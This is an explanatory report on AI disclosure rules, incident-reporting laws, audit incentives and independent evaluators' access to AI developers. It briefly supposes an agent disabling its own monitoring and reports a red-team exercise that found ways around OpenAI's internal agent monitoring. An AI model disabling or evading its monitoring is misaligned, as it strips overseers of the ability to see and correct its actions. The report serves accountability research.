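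Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of these topics. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher than others, but companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign, so the difference isn't evidence that the code changed anything.

### Incident reports and compulsory audits

Several US states have passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to report serious failures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. It is the first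 state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

A report of a failure can be more useful to a deployer than a description of how a model is supposed to work. If one company reported that an agent had disabled its monitoring, others could check their own agents for the same fault. But these laws aren't designed to find unfair lending or hiring, so a bank whose loan model refuses too many women would have nothing to report under them.

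It is too early to measure the effects of these state laws. New York's and Illinois's are not yet in force, and California's has been in force for less than a year. Even later, counts of reported incidents will be hard to interpret, because a rise could come from more dangerous models or from more honest reporting.

### Why silence can be cheaper

Companies usually choose how to explain their own systems, and they have an incentive to choose the explanation that draws the fewest complaints. Explanation methods often give different reasons for the same decision, so a lender that refuses an application could try several methods and report the most acceptable reason. Reporting an inaccurate reason would break US credit law, but the applicant sees only the reason the lender chose, so a regulator would probably have to examine the model to detect the inaccuracy.

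Publishing a bad result can also help people sue. Under Local Law 144, fines can reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 over a year. Suppose an employer thinks that not publishing carries a 1% chance of that full fine, an expected cost of $5,475. If publishing a poor parity ratio would add a 1% chance of losing a $5 million discrimination case, the expected cost of publishing would be $50,000. These probabilities and the $5 million are invented, but Wright and colleagues think lawyers may advise employers not to publish for similar reasons. They also point out that no federal body has protected employers from liability for what these audits reveal.

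The EEOC's decision to rescind the four-fifths rule may make publication less risky, but applicants can still sue over disparate impact. An employer can also avoid learning of a problem by never commissioning an audit. Wright and colleagues compare this with deliberate ignorance in environmental regulation, where firms avoid measurements that could be used against them.

Companies have a better reason to resist when the rules are costly. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce complains that Colorado has not estimated what its rules would cost businesses. The state issued an interim draft in October 2026, less than three months before companies had to comply. The Chamber wants at least 12 more months. It has a stake in the matter because it represents the businesses that would pay, but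 a small lender could plausibly struggle to prepare for rules that are not yet final.

Colorado companies may also have little reason to fear enforcement. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, and must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. According to Crenshaw, the state has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. However, an applicant with evidence of bias could still sue under existing discrimination laws.

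From 2028, the attorney general must report how many cases the state has brought and how often it has let companies correct violations. These figures will measure how actively the state enforces the law, but not whether lenders and employers make fairer decisions. To find that out, researchers would need approval or hiring rates from before and after the law, preferably with a comparison group in another state.

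### What outsiders can do with access

Even a weak duty can give outsiders a way to test a system, sue its owner or compare it with others. The customer in the Dun & Bradstreet case, which concerned a contract worth €10 a month, used her right to information to obtain an EU-wide ruling on what companies must explain. The ruling came three years after the Austrian court referred the case in February 2022. Because it didn't settle whether her score was fair, it is evidence that a right to information can change legal obligations, but not that it improves credit decisions.

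Obermeyer and colleagues' study of the health risk score is a better example of a correction, because it led to a less biased version of the score. This happened because the researchers had unusually good data and the company was willing to cooperate, not because of a disclosure law.

Some AI providers now give outsiders much deeper access. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can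 redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

An earlier test at OpenAI suggests that such access can lead to changes. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for ways around the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports several. The researchers also found that, when testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn from rewards. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. It may have already planned to do so, so the test may not have caused the change. But outsiders who saw only published documents would have had little chance of finding the gap.

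Redactions can prevent readers from checking an assessor's conclusions. In November 2026, METR estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and said the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. The public learned that an independent assessor disagreed with the company, but could not check much of the assessor's reasoning.

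These agreements cover the providers' models and safeguards, not a bank's loan system or an employer's résumé screening. A deployer that wanted a similar check would have to hire its own assessor, give the assessor access to its decisions and outcomes, and agree beforehand to let the assessor publish bad results.
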